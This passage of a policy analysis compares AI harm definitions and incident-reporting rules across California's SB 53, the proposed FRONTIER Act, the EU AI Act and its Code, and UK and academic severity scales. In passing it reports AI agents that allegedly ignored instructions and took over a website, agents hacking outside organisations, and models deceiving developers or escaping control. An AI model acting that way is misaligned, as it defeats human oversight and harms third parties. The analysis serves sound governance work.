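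The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, restored the single-incident rule a month after the June draft. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives uses California's figures for people and money. It adds a comma before "arising from a single incident", which makes it clearer that the rule applies to deaths and injuries as well as property. Like SB 53, it counts intangible property and leaves out lost share value. The text of 22 July still has blanks for the bill number and the committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026.

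The FRONTIER Act differs most from California's definition in its weapons clause. It adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". The attack on a power grid in the discussion of xAI, which a hacker directed step by step, probably falls outside California's definition. Under the federal bill, the model's help with a cyber weapon could be enough to include it. Help below expert level could also count if it isn't publicly available.

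Under the new wording, however, a developer could argue that any help a popular chatbot gives is "publicly available", because anyone can use the chatbot. The sponsors presumably meant help available from other sources. Another exclusion in the same bill supports that reading, since it refers to information publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model". A court would probably read the two provisions together, but adding the same words to the weapons clause would make that reading more certain.

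The FRONTIER Act also gives some weight to how far a harm exceeds the floor. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to be assessed by licensed independent organisations. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. A risk of 60 million deaths should therefore weigh far more than an equally likely risk of 60, a distinction that SB 53's floor does not make. The bill's definitions provide no scale or formula for this weighing, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

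### A lower bar for reporting, but only for some events

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and the threshold for one can be much lower than 50 people. There are four kinds of incident. The opening section described two of them, a harmful loss of control and deception of the developer. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth occurs when someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds.

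The injury does not have to be serious, so one broken finger after a loss of control is enough. This is a lower bar for injury than in the EU's definition of a "serious incident". The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule but allows only 72 hours for other incidents, according to Gluck.

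Property damage alone is reportable only if it meets the threshold for catastrophic risk. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million of data, but injures nobody and deceives nobody. The developer has no duty to report the incident, because the damage is below $1 billion and a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the damage were $1.1 billion, the developer would have to report the incident as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. Gluck and the Future of Privacy Forum both include property damage in their descriptions of a reportable loss of control. The July draft covered it, but the enacted reporting rule does not.

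The law has a similar gap for deliberate misuse. If a customer used a model's expert-level help to make a chemical weapon that killed 20 people, the attack would involve neither stolen weights nor a developer losing control of its model. It would be reportable only as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, which seems to require more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly committee apparently expected the law to cover more. Its example of an incident that a developer must report immediately is the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon", and it does not mention anyone being harmed. The law's text does not clearly require a report in that case unless the weapon has already caused a catastrophe.

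Earlier versions came closer to what the committee described. SB 1047 and New York's original bill both covered events that showed a higher risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights, even if no harm had followed. SB 53's July draft also made unauthorised access to the weights reportable by itself. Legislators then restricted some categories to events that "actually result in harm", as the September analysis puts it. That reduces the number of reports, but a report of stolen weights is most useful to the authorities before anyone uses them. Of SB 53's four categories, only deception clearly works as an early warning. The FRONTIER Act would return to the older approach, making unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control reportable even if nobody had been injured.

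### What California can revise

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions every year, and the first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider recent evidence, international standards, federal law and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. It then recommends changes to the legislature, which decides whether to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

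The review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The three terms use computing power and revenue to determine which models and companies the law applies to. The department could advise the legislature to replace the 10^26 threshold because smaller models had become dangerous, but it has no duty to consider whether 50 people or $1 billion is still the right floor. A legislator could propose a new figure at any time, but no regular process would prompt it.

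This is a narrow use of the advice California received. The expert group wanted mechanisms to update the "specific quantitative values" in thresholds for deciding which models and developers to regulate and, if necessary, to change the metrics. The legislature followed that advice for those thresholds, but the same reasoning applies to severity. Inflation will reduce the real value of $1 billion, and several years of incident reports may show that the single-incident rule excludes the most common kinds of serious harm.

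The FRONTIER Act has the same limitation. An official in the Department of Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but could not lower them or change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Gluck reports that New York, unlike California, gives its regulators direct rulemaking authority. Even so, a regulator ordinarily cannot replace a number written into a statute.

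## European Union: systemic risk without a casualty figure

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk", its term for the largest dangers, by where a risk comes from, what it threatens and how far it can spread. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or euros. Under the Code of Practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, a company must estimate how severe each systemic risk is, but it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

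### What the AI Act counts as systemic or serious

Under Article 3, point 65, of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A danger that is just as great with much older models, such as the mass production of spam, probably doesn't qualify. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter consider this condition the core of the definition. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter on the assumption that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

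The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market". This test is a poor fit for harms such as a nerve agent attack, and it probably reflects the EU's power to regulate its single market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The effects must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to businesses that build products on its model and then to their customers. Article 3 doesn't define "significant" or "at scale", which are its main indications of size.

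The definition covers much more than death and damage because it includes harm to rights and society. Suppose thousands of employers use hiring tools built on the same model, and the model consistently ranks applicants with foreign names lower. This could violate the rights of millions of people, but it could never meet California's definition of catastrophic risk because it involves no deaths or property loss. Whether it was a systemic risk would depend partly on whether the bias was specific to the most advanced models. It might not be, since bias was a problem before those models existed.

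The Act defines risk as the combination of probability and severity, so every systemic risk has a severity, but the law sets no minimum severity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but did not change this definition.

A "serious incident", in point 49, has already happened. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

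- someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death meets the definition, but most of the other outcomes depend on adjectives such as "serious" and "irreversible". A power cut that engineers repair in six hours, for example, may be serious but not irreversible. The item on fundamental rights has no such qualifier, so read literally, it would cover a single unlawful decision about one person. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the terms are vague or undefined.

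The European Commission (2025) tried to explain them in draft guidance that September. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), notes that the draft lists factors for assessing harm to property, such as the property's significance and the permanence of the damage. But the guidance is for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category whose rules the EU has since postponed to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The guidance expressly excludes the duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the developers of those models cannot rely on it directly.

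### Where severity enters the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a company to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse them and then decide whether they are acceptable. The company must do all of this before it puts the model on the European market.

Appendix 1 guides the identification. The company starts with the five types of harm in the Act's definition and a long list of examples, including major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. It then examines the nature of each risk. Besides the conditions in the Act, it considers whether the risk

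- grows with the model's capabilities;
- grows with the number of people the model reaches;
- can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- can set off other risks;
- is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- allows a few people to do disproportionate harm.

This list does not include the number of victims, but a company unsure how to read Appendix 1 should consider the probability and severity of the harm.

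Every signatory must assess four risks, whether or not they pass this test: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For these risks, the list largely replaces a severity floor like California's. For example, a poison that could kill at most five people falls below California's floor of more than 50, but in Europe it belongs to a category that signatories must assess, and the small death toll matters only when they estimate how severe the risk is. The descriptions of cyber offence and manipulation refer to size, with phrases such as "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and "large populations", but give no numbers.

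Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the "probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They may express the result in numbers, words or both. The measure's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a matrix with ranges for probability and damage. The damage range is written as "X-Y EUR damage", so signatories fill in the amounts themselves. Two signatories could both follow the measure even if one reserved "high" impact for more than 10,000 deaths and the other used it for more than ten.

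The Code gives no casualty figure, but it does use numbers elsewhere. For security against hackers, its glossary describes a typical outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The glossary has no entry for severity.

Measure 4.1 covers how a company decides whether systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, the company must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the company has decided in advance what it will do if the next model is more dangerous. A tier may also include an estimate of risk. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, why this makes the risks acceptable, and what margin it leaves for error. It can proceed with the model only if it judges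 the risks acceptable.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows how little a framework needs a severity figure. One of its cyber tiers covers a model that can carry out damaging attacks by itself, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The measurable threshold is solving, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR says that success at this level could lead to significant damage to critical infrastructure, but does not quantify the damage. It also notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers.

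Each developer therefore decides for itself how much severity matters when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose two developers both estimate a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model will help someone kill 5,000 people, an expected toll of one death every two years. If one considers this risk acceptable and the other does not, both must justify their answers, but Measure 4.1 has no figure that would show either to be wrong.

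The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, can challenge the justification. Companies have to send it their full frameworks and, for each model, a report with their risk estimates and a detailed case for why the remaining risk is acceptable. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office also commented on clauses that let a company take more risk when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, but this does not determine the standard a developer starts from.

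The Code also requires companies to use tiers for the four mandatory risks, and allows other criteria instead only for other risks. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, but OpenAI's published compliance framework has no tiers for it. That document is a summary, so the version OpenAI sends to the AI Office may include them. If it doesn't, OpenAI seems to be departing from Measure 4.1.

It is unclear whether any earlier draft of the Code proposed a casualty or damage figure. The drafters had considered key performance indicators, but left them out of the version described in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and told readers not to expect any in the final text. These indicators might only have measured whether companies were keeping their commitments, so their removal doesn't show that the drafters considered and rejected a severity threshold.

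### Deadlines that rank urgency, not size

The Code is more exact about incidents. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for a first report is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
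| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The table ranks kinds of harm by how quickly the authorities need to know about them, not by severity. If a model helped to permanently disable a water treatment plant and nobody fell ill, the developer would have two days to report it. If a model contributed to a poisoning that killed 400 people, the developer would have ten days, the same as for one death. Even a hacked database would have a shorter deadline than those deaths. The order makes sense because a failing water supply can harm many more people within days if the authorities do not act, whereas a report cannot reverse a death.

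The developer must describe the harm and the victims in its report, and give more detail when the harm is more severe. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). None of the nine kinds of information listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* is a severity rating. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

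The five-day deadline raises a legal problem because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include cybersecurity breaches among its listed results, and the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's wording under the Code itself. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The AI Office could reply that stealing an asset worth billions of euros is serious harm to property. The Code clearly treats such a theft as reportable, but the Act leaves unclear whether it is.

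The Code also covers "near misses", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can be a reason for a company to reassess its framework or update its report on a model. Companies don't have to report a near miss on its own, but they may have to include data on near misses when they report a related serious incident.

### Comparing like with like

The EU's term "serious incident" often appears alongside the American term "catastrophic risk". CSIS, for example, contrasts the American figures of 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion with the EU's list of serious incidents, and writes that the AI Act "goes the furthest". CSIS also includes cybersecurity breaches in the Act's definition, although they appear only in the Code's deadlines. This comparison makes the EU's threshold seem to be one death, compared with more than 50 in California.

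In the EU, a "serious incident" is an event that must be reported after it happens. The corresponding Californian term is "critical safety incident", not "catastrophic risk". California uses "catastrophic risk" to define which future harms a developer must plan for, as the EU does with "systemic risk".

| Job | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which risks a developer must manage | Systemic risk: no casualty or damage figure | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
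| Deciding which events a developer must report | Serious incident: one death, or one of the other listed harms | Critical safety incident: any death or bodily injury after a loss of control, for example |

Much of the apparent gap in reporting disappears when corresponding rules are compared, since both systems can require a report after a single death. They differ in which causes count. If someone dies after a chatbot gives wrong advice about mixing medicines, the death can be a serious incident in Europe. In California it would probably not be reportable, because the model did not escape control and nobody had stolen or altered its weights. California has the lower threshold for injuries, but it applies only after certain kinds of failure.

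For planning, California sets a numerical threshold and Europe does not, so Europe's threshold cannot be expressed as a fiftieth, or any other fraction, of California's. OpenAI uses an American-style figure as an example of both, which makes the two definitions look closer than they are. CSIS is still right that developers have more risks to control in Europe, but the inclusion of manipulation and fundamental rights in systemic risk is better evidence for this than the list of reportable events.

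### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It prefers to begin with technical discussions. Mätzler, a lawyer, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

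The first public disputes have been about the lower threshold, the one for reporting. In early September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes an event in May in which thousands of the company's AI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of the site. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compared the event with the Act's definition and found no obvious match, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the site was a dormant wiki. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had reason to report it anyway, because it had just promised to disclose more and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

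The same month, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, called "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. OpenAI reported one doubtful case but not the other, and the Commission did not explain the threshold in its public comments.

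Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, according to guidelines quoted in METR's template, the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and the Code covers development before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

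According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. The Commission does not appear to have published guidance on how severe a systemic risk must be, or on how much systemic risk a developer may accept.

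*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events. This is partly an exaggeration for Europe, where the Code sets deadlines and minimum contents for reports. But companies there still decide whether an event is serious enough to report.

### Whether the EU should set a figure

Many of the harms in the EU's definition, such as election interference, have no natural unit, so a legal threshold in deaths or euros would exclude them. A developer given only a threshold might also stop analysing a risk if it expected the harm to fall just below it. The Code requires developers to consider the kind of harm before its size.

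The Code also separates very large harms from smaller ones, which SB 53's floor does not. Measure 3.4 requires a severity estimate for every systemic risk, and the depth of the assessment should be proportionate to the risk. A company also cannot quietly choose its standard after seeing the test results. CSET considers it critical that developers define their tiers beforehand, because this stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A company may revise its framework between models, which weakens this protection, but it must record the reasons and notify the AI Office within five business days of confirming the change.

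The law sets no common casualty figure that the AI Office could check every company against, so the office has to examine each company's risk tiers and the reasoning behind them. Much therefore depends on whether it can tell a good justification from a bad one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation to give this work at least 160 staff by 2030. The chairs who drafted the chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. They also wanted regular reviews of the Code, for instance every two years, and continuing guidance on how to comply.

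CSET points out that commercial interests can easily get in the way of caution when a company decides how much risk to impose on everyone else. Public scrutiny is a limited check, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public may therefore see only that a company rates a risk "moderate", even though the company might have given the AI Office a precise estimate.

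These objections justify requiring companies to say what their severity ratings mean, but not setting a single floor for all systemic risks, which would exclude too much. The AI Office could ask every signatory to attach a range of deaths or euros to words such as "moderate" and "critical" wherever the harm can be counted, and to publish the ranges. This would not require amending the Act, since signatories have agreed to read the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance. For manipulation and violations of rights, the ratings could be defined by the number of people affected and whether the harm can be undone.

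## Severity scales with several levels

If the AI Office asked companies to attach ranges of deaths or euros to words such as "moderate" and "critical", each company would have to write a severity scale. Unlike a floor, a scale shows how far a harm exceeds the minimum. For example, a developer's safeguards might reduce the worst plausible outcome of a biological attack from 60 million deaths to 6,000. Both outcomes exceed California's floor of more than 50 casualties and OpenAI's floor of thousands, so the attack would meet both definitions with or without the safeguards. On a scale with enough levels, the safeguards would lower the attack's severity rating.

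### Six levels, from one death to half a billion

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has one of the widest scales for AI. It adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. An assessor traces a chain of events from a model's abilities to a harm in the world, then assigns the harm one of six Harm Severity Levels and estimates its likelihood. Each figure below is the minimum for its level.

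| Level | Deaths | Damage | Geopolitical sign | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | Diplomatic dispute with small trade sanctions | Bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | Border skirmishes | Plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Regional conflict with limited warfare | 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | Conflict between major powers in a strategic region | Iraq War, Brexit |
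| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | Large-scale invasion or conventional war | Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Nuclear war between major nuclear powers | Third World War |

On this scale, the safeguards in the biological example would lower the worst outcome from level 5 to level 3.

The death tolls come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. To find the upper limit of a level, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with the eighth, and round the result:

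Upper limit of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Level 1 ends at about 20 deaths because the eighth Fibonacci number is 21. Each later limit is the previous one multiplied by the next Fibonacci number, so level 2 ends at about 700 deaths (21 × 34 = 714) and level 3 at about 40,000 (714 × 55 = 39,270). By the same formula, level 6, the top level, would end at 117 billion deaths, more than ten times the number of people alive, so it has no practical limit.

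The multiplier between levels grows from 20 between the first two to about 140 between the last two, whereas on a powers-of-ten scale it would stay the same. Wisakanto and colleagues say this reflects how AI's effects can cascade through society, from local incidents to threats to civilisation. That is a good reason for the scale to reach very high, but it doesn't explain why one step should multiply the harm by 57 and the next by 88. They also say they chose the starting point to produce practical levels, which is probably the better explanation. The wide steps keep the number of levels small but lose detail at the top. An epidemic that killed 4 million people and one that killed 400 million would both be level 5.

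### What a death is worth on the scale

Wisakanto and colleagues set the death tolls first, then "translated" them into amounts of other harms that they treat as equally severe. They do not state how much financial damage is equivalent to one death, but their thresholds imply $10 million. Level 2, for example, starts at $200 million in damage or 20 deaths, and Levels 1, 3 and 5 have the same ratio. The two figures in California's law imply twice as much, $20 million per casualty.

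Level 4 does not fit, because $40 billion divided by 40,000 deaths is only $1 million per death. The table is probably missing a zero. With $400 billion, the rate would again be $10 million, and Hurricane Katrina, which did well over $100 billion of damage, would belong in level 3, where Wisakanto and colleagues list it. Their figures for unemployment also support the correction. They treat about 300 people out of work for at least a year as equivalent to one death, and they keep to that rate at level 4, with 12 million people. (Level 5 of that row has another likely misprint. It drops to 15,000 people, when the same rate would give about a billion.)

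A missing zero in the printed scale would put a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage at level 4 instead of the correct level 3. Wisakanto and colleagues combine severity and likelihood into a risk score from 0 to 9. If the chance of the attack were one in 500,000, the error would raise its score from 2 to 4.

The rate also changes at level 6, probably for a different reason. A dollar figure cannot usefully exceed the world's total wealth, even if the number of deaths keeps rising. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would correspond to $5 quadrillion, roughly ten times common estimates of that wealth. The printed figure of $400 trillion is much closer to those estimates.

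Many people would object to any such rate because it puts a price on lives. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which covers when an AI incident should trigger a wider response, accepts much of this objection. It acknowledges that a shared scale treats deaths, psychological distress and violations of dignity as comparable, and does not claim that this is value-neutral.

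A single floor has the same problem, since California's law also pairs a number of casualties with a sum of money. Leaving money out would avoid putting a price on lives, but it would also exclude a cyberattack that ruined thousands of businesses without killing anyone. It would be more practical to publish the exchange rate between casualties and money, along with the reasons for it. Readers could then object to the rate itself, and the error at level 4 would have been easier to spot.

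Assessors could also use a published rate to classify an event that causes several kinds of harm. An attack that killed 15 people and did $150 million of damage would be level 1 by either measure alone. But at $10 million per death, the combined harm is equivalent to 30 deaths, which is level 2. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate each relevant kind of harm, but do not say whether to add them.

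### British levels and the word "catastrophic"

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) compares risks such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on a single scale, rating the impact of each as minor, limited, moderate, significant or catastrophic. The register is the public version of the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the rating is based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment.

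Each step up this scale also multiplies the harm by a large factor. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, calls the impact scale logarithmic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that in the 2026 edition, a moderate risk can involve up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. The catastrophic level covers more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. "Significant" presumably falls between them.

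A scale with several levels lets the government record changes that a single threshold would miss. In 2020 it rated cyberattacks as minor, expecting them to disrupt essential services for less than 12 hours and cost tens of millions of pounds. A later edition raised cyberattacks on infrastructure to moderate, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. In 2026 the government raised the failure of water infrastructure to catastrophic because new analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than it had expected.

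The highest level still has a minimum but no maximum. An industrial explosion that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed 600,000 would both be rated catastrophic. The scale by Wisakanto and colleagues places the explosion in level 3 and the pandemic in level 4.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on threats such as terrorism, uses a scale whose "severe" level covers 101 to 1,000 deaths or billions of pounds in economic impact. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* draws on this level for its own definition.

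The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ranks AI events without numerical thresholds. An AI "hazard" could lead to harm, while an "incident" has already caused some. A "serious incident" includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, and a "disaster" disrupts a community or society so badly that it may struggle to cope using its own resources. Whether an event is a disaster therefore depends on who suffers the harm. A cyberattack that shut down ten hospitals might be a disaster for a small island state but not for Germany.

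At the other extreme, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves "catastrophic risk" for far larger harms, such as several million deaths or a severe upheaval in the world's political and social order. Many writers call harm on this scale a *global* catastrophe. If "several million" means three million, Chin's example is 60,000 times California's figure of 50, although both definitions use the same term.

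| Source | Term | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| National Protective Security Authority | Severe | 101 to 1,000 deaths |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Severe | About 700 to 40,000 deaths |
| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured |
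| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million deaths, as an example |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Globally catastrophic | At least 500 million deaths |

A harm rated "severe" on one scale can be larger than one rated "catastrophic" on another. An attack that killed 20,000 people would be severe on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale but catastrophic in the British register.

### Proposals for a common AI scale

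AI companies do not share a severity scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) supports sorting risks by severity so that organisations can match their resources to the likelihood and impact of each risk. It cites the British register's figures for a catastrophe, as well as the American emergency agency FEMA, which defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption and gives no number.

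The Forum discusses severity but does not propose a set of levels. It notes that estimates for AI are less developed than those for nuclear engineering, where analysts often have historical rates of component failure. Numerical estimates for AI often depend on expert consultation instead. This justifies caution about probabilities, but a company can define a severity level as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths without knowing how likely such an event is.

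*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standard scales with bands for deaths and property damage. The bands for deaths include 0 to 10 and 11 to 100, and extend to 10 million. If they kept rising by powers of ten, seven bands would cover that range. They would distinguish an epidemic that killed 50,000 people from one that killed 3 million, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues put both in level 4. The recommendations allow separate scales for particular sectors or types of harm, and suggest tables that CSET researchers published in 2023 as a working example.

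*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, adapted those CSET tables and a later source into a five-level scale. It describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, discrimination and loss of privacy. Level 2, "minor", covers moderate to severe injuries without deaths, or between $10,000 and $1 million of property damage. The top level covers more than a million deaths, or losses of at least $100 billion. Those two thresholds equate one death with $100,000 of losses, whereas the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues usually equates it with $10 million.

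This difference would complicate merging the two scales. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion would reach the top level in the expert study but only level 3 or 4 of six on the other scale, depending on whether the figure given for level 4 is missing a zero. As of early December 2026, no standards body or government AI safety institute appears to have adopted a common severity scale for AI.

### False precision

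A rating of "level 3" can make a guess look like a measurement. Wisakanto and colleagues say their wide bands reduce false precision because an assessor does not have to choose an exact figure. For example, an attack that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 20,000 are both level 3. Wisakanto and colleagues also require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions, and have teams compare their reasoning when their estimates differ widely. The UK Cabinet Office's 2023 method gave each score a confidence rating and showed the uncertainty with lines around each point on its charts.

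Even with wide bands, an estimate can span two levels. A range of 300 to 3,000 deaths, for example, includes both level 2 and level 3. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors give one scenario several ratings, but the summary reports the highest risk score. If a team still disagrees after discussion, it also keeps the highest estimate. Both rules guard against underestimating a danger, but they make the published score a cautious upper estimate rather than an estimate of the most likely outcome.

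Doing arithmetic on severity levels can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses AI incidents rated from 0 to 5 for severity. It uses the ratings only to rank incidents, because the difference between levels 1 and 2 may not equal the difference between levels 4 and 5. It therefore calculates with the number or share of incidents at each level rather than with the ratings themselves.

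Averaging Harm Severity Levels can understate the average harm. An accident that kills one person is level 1 and a war that kills 3.5 million is level 5, so their average level is 3. But their average death toll is about 1.75 million, which is level 4.

The combined risk score has a similar weakness. A one in five chance of killing 700 people and a one in 100,000 chance of killing 500 million both score 7, although the expected death tolls are 140 and 5,000. A company that ranked its risks by this score alone would treat the two as equally urgent.

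### Elections and other harms without a unit

Some harms are hard to quantify. *Designing escalation criteria* warns that thresholds work better for deaths and property damage than for harms that are diffuse, build up slowly or fall mainly on marginalised groups. Institutions may then miss these harms. The paper proposes "vulnerability modifiers" to make part of this imbalance explicit, but acknowledges that they do not resolve it.

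Wisakanto and colleagues describe severity in words where numbers are unavailable. Their levels for social disruption range from large protests with significant economic effects to widespread civilisational collapse. For harms such as a loss of public trust, they suggest structured expert judgement. They also report risk scores separately for six areas, including "governance breakdown", because a single total would hide how a system might harm society. These approaches are reasonable, although experts could disagree about how much trust a country had lost.

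The scale in the expert study covers harm to democracy directly, placing "Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" at level 2, alongside a city-wide power cut. That seems far too low for a campaign that changed who governed a country, although it might suit a failed attempt to influence a local vote. The description does not distinguish between the two. Critics can at least dispute this specific judgement, whereas a floor based only on deaths and property damage would leave out both kinds of campaign.

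In 2026, the British register added a risk of interference in democratic processes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this includes attacks on election infrastructure, voter intimidation, and the theft and release of sensitive information. The government can rate such an event from 1 to 5, but the scale is for events that happen within a limited time, such as a leak of stolen documents a week before an election. It would not cover a gradual loss of trust in elections over ten years. The government therefore classes the long-term effects of AI as a "chronic" risk and assesses them by a separate method.

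## How the same events fare under each definition

The table below lists, by date, the definitions that AI developers, legislators and reviewers have used since 2023. It leaves out the multi-level scales, which rank harms instead of setting a single minimum.

| Definition and date | People | Do injuries count? | Money | Kind of loss | One incident only? | Link between model and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
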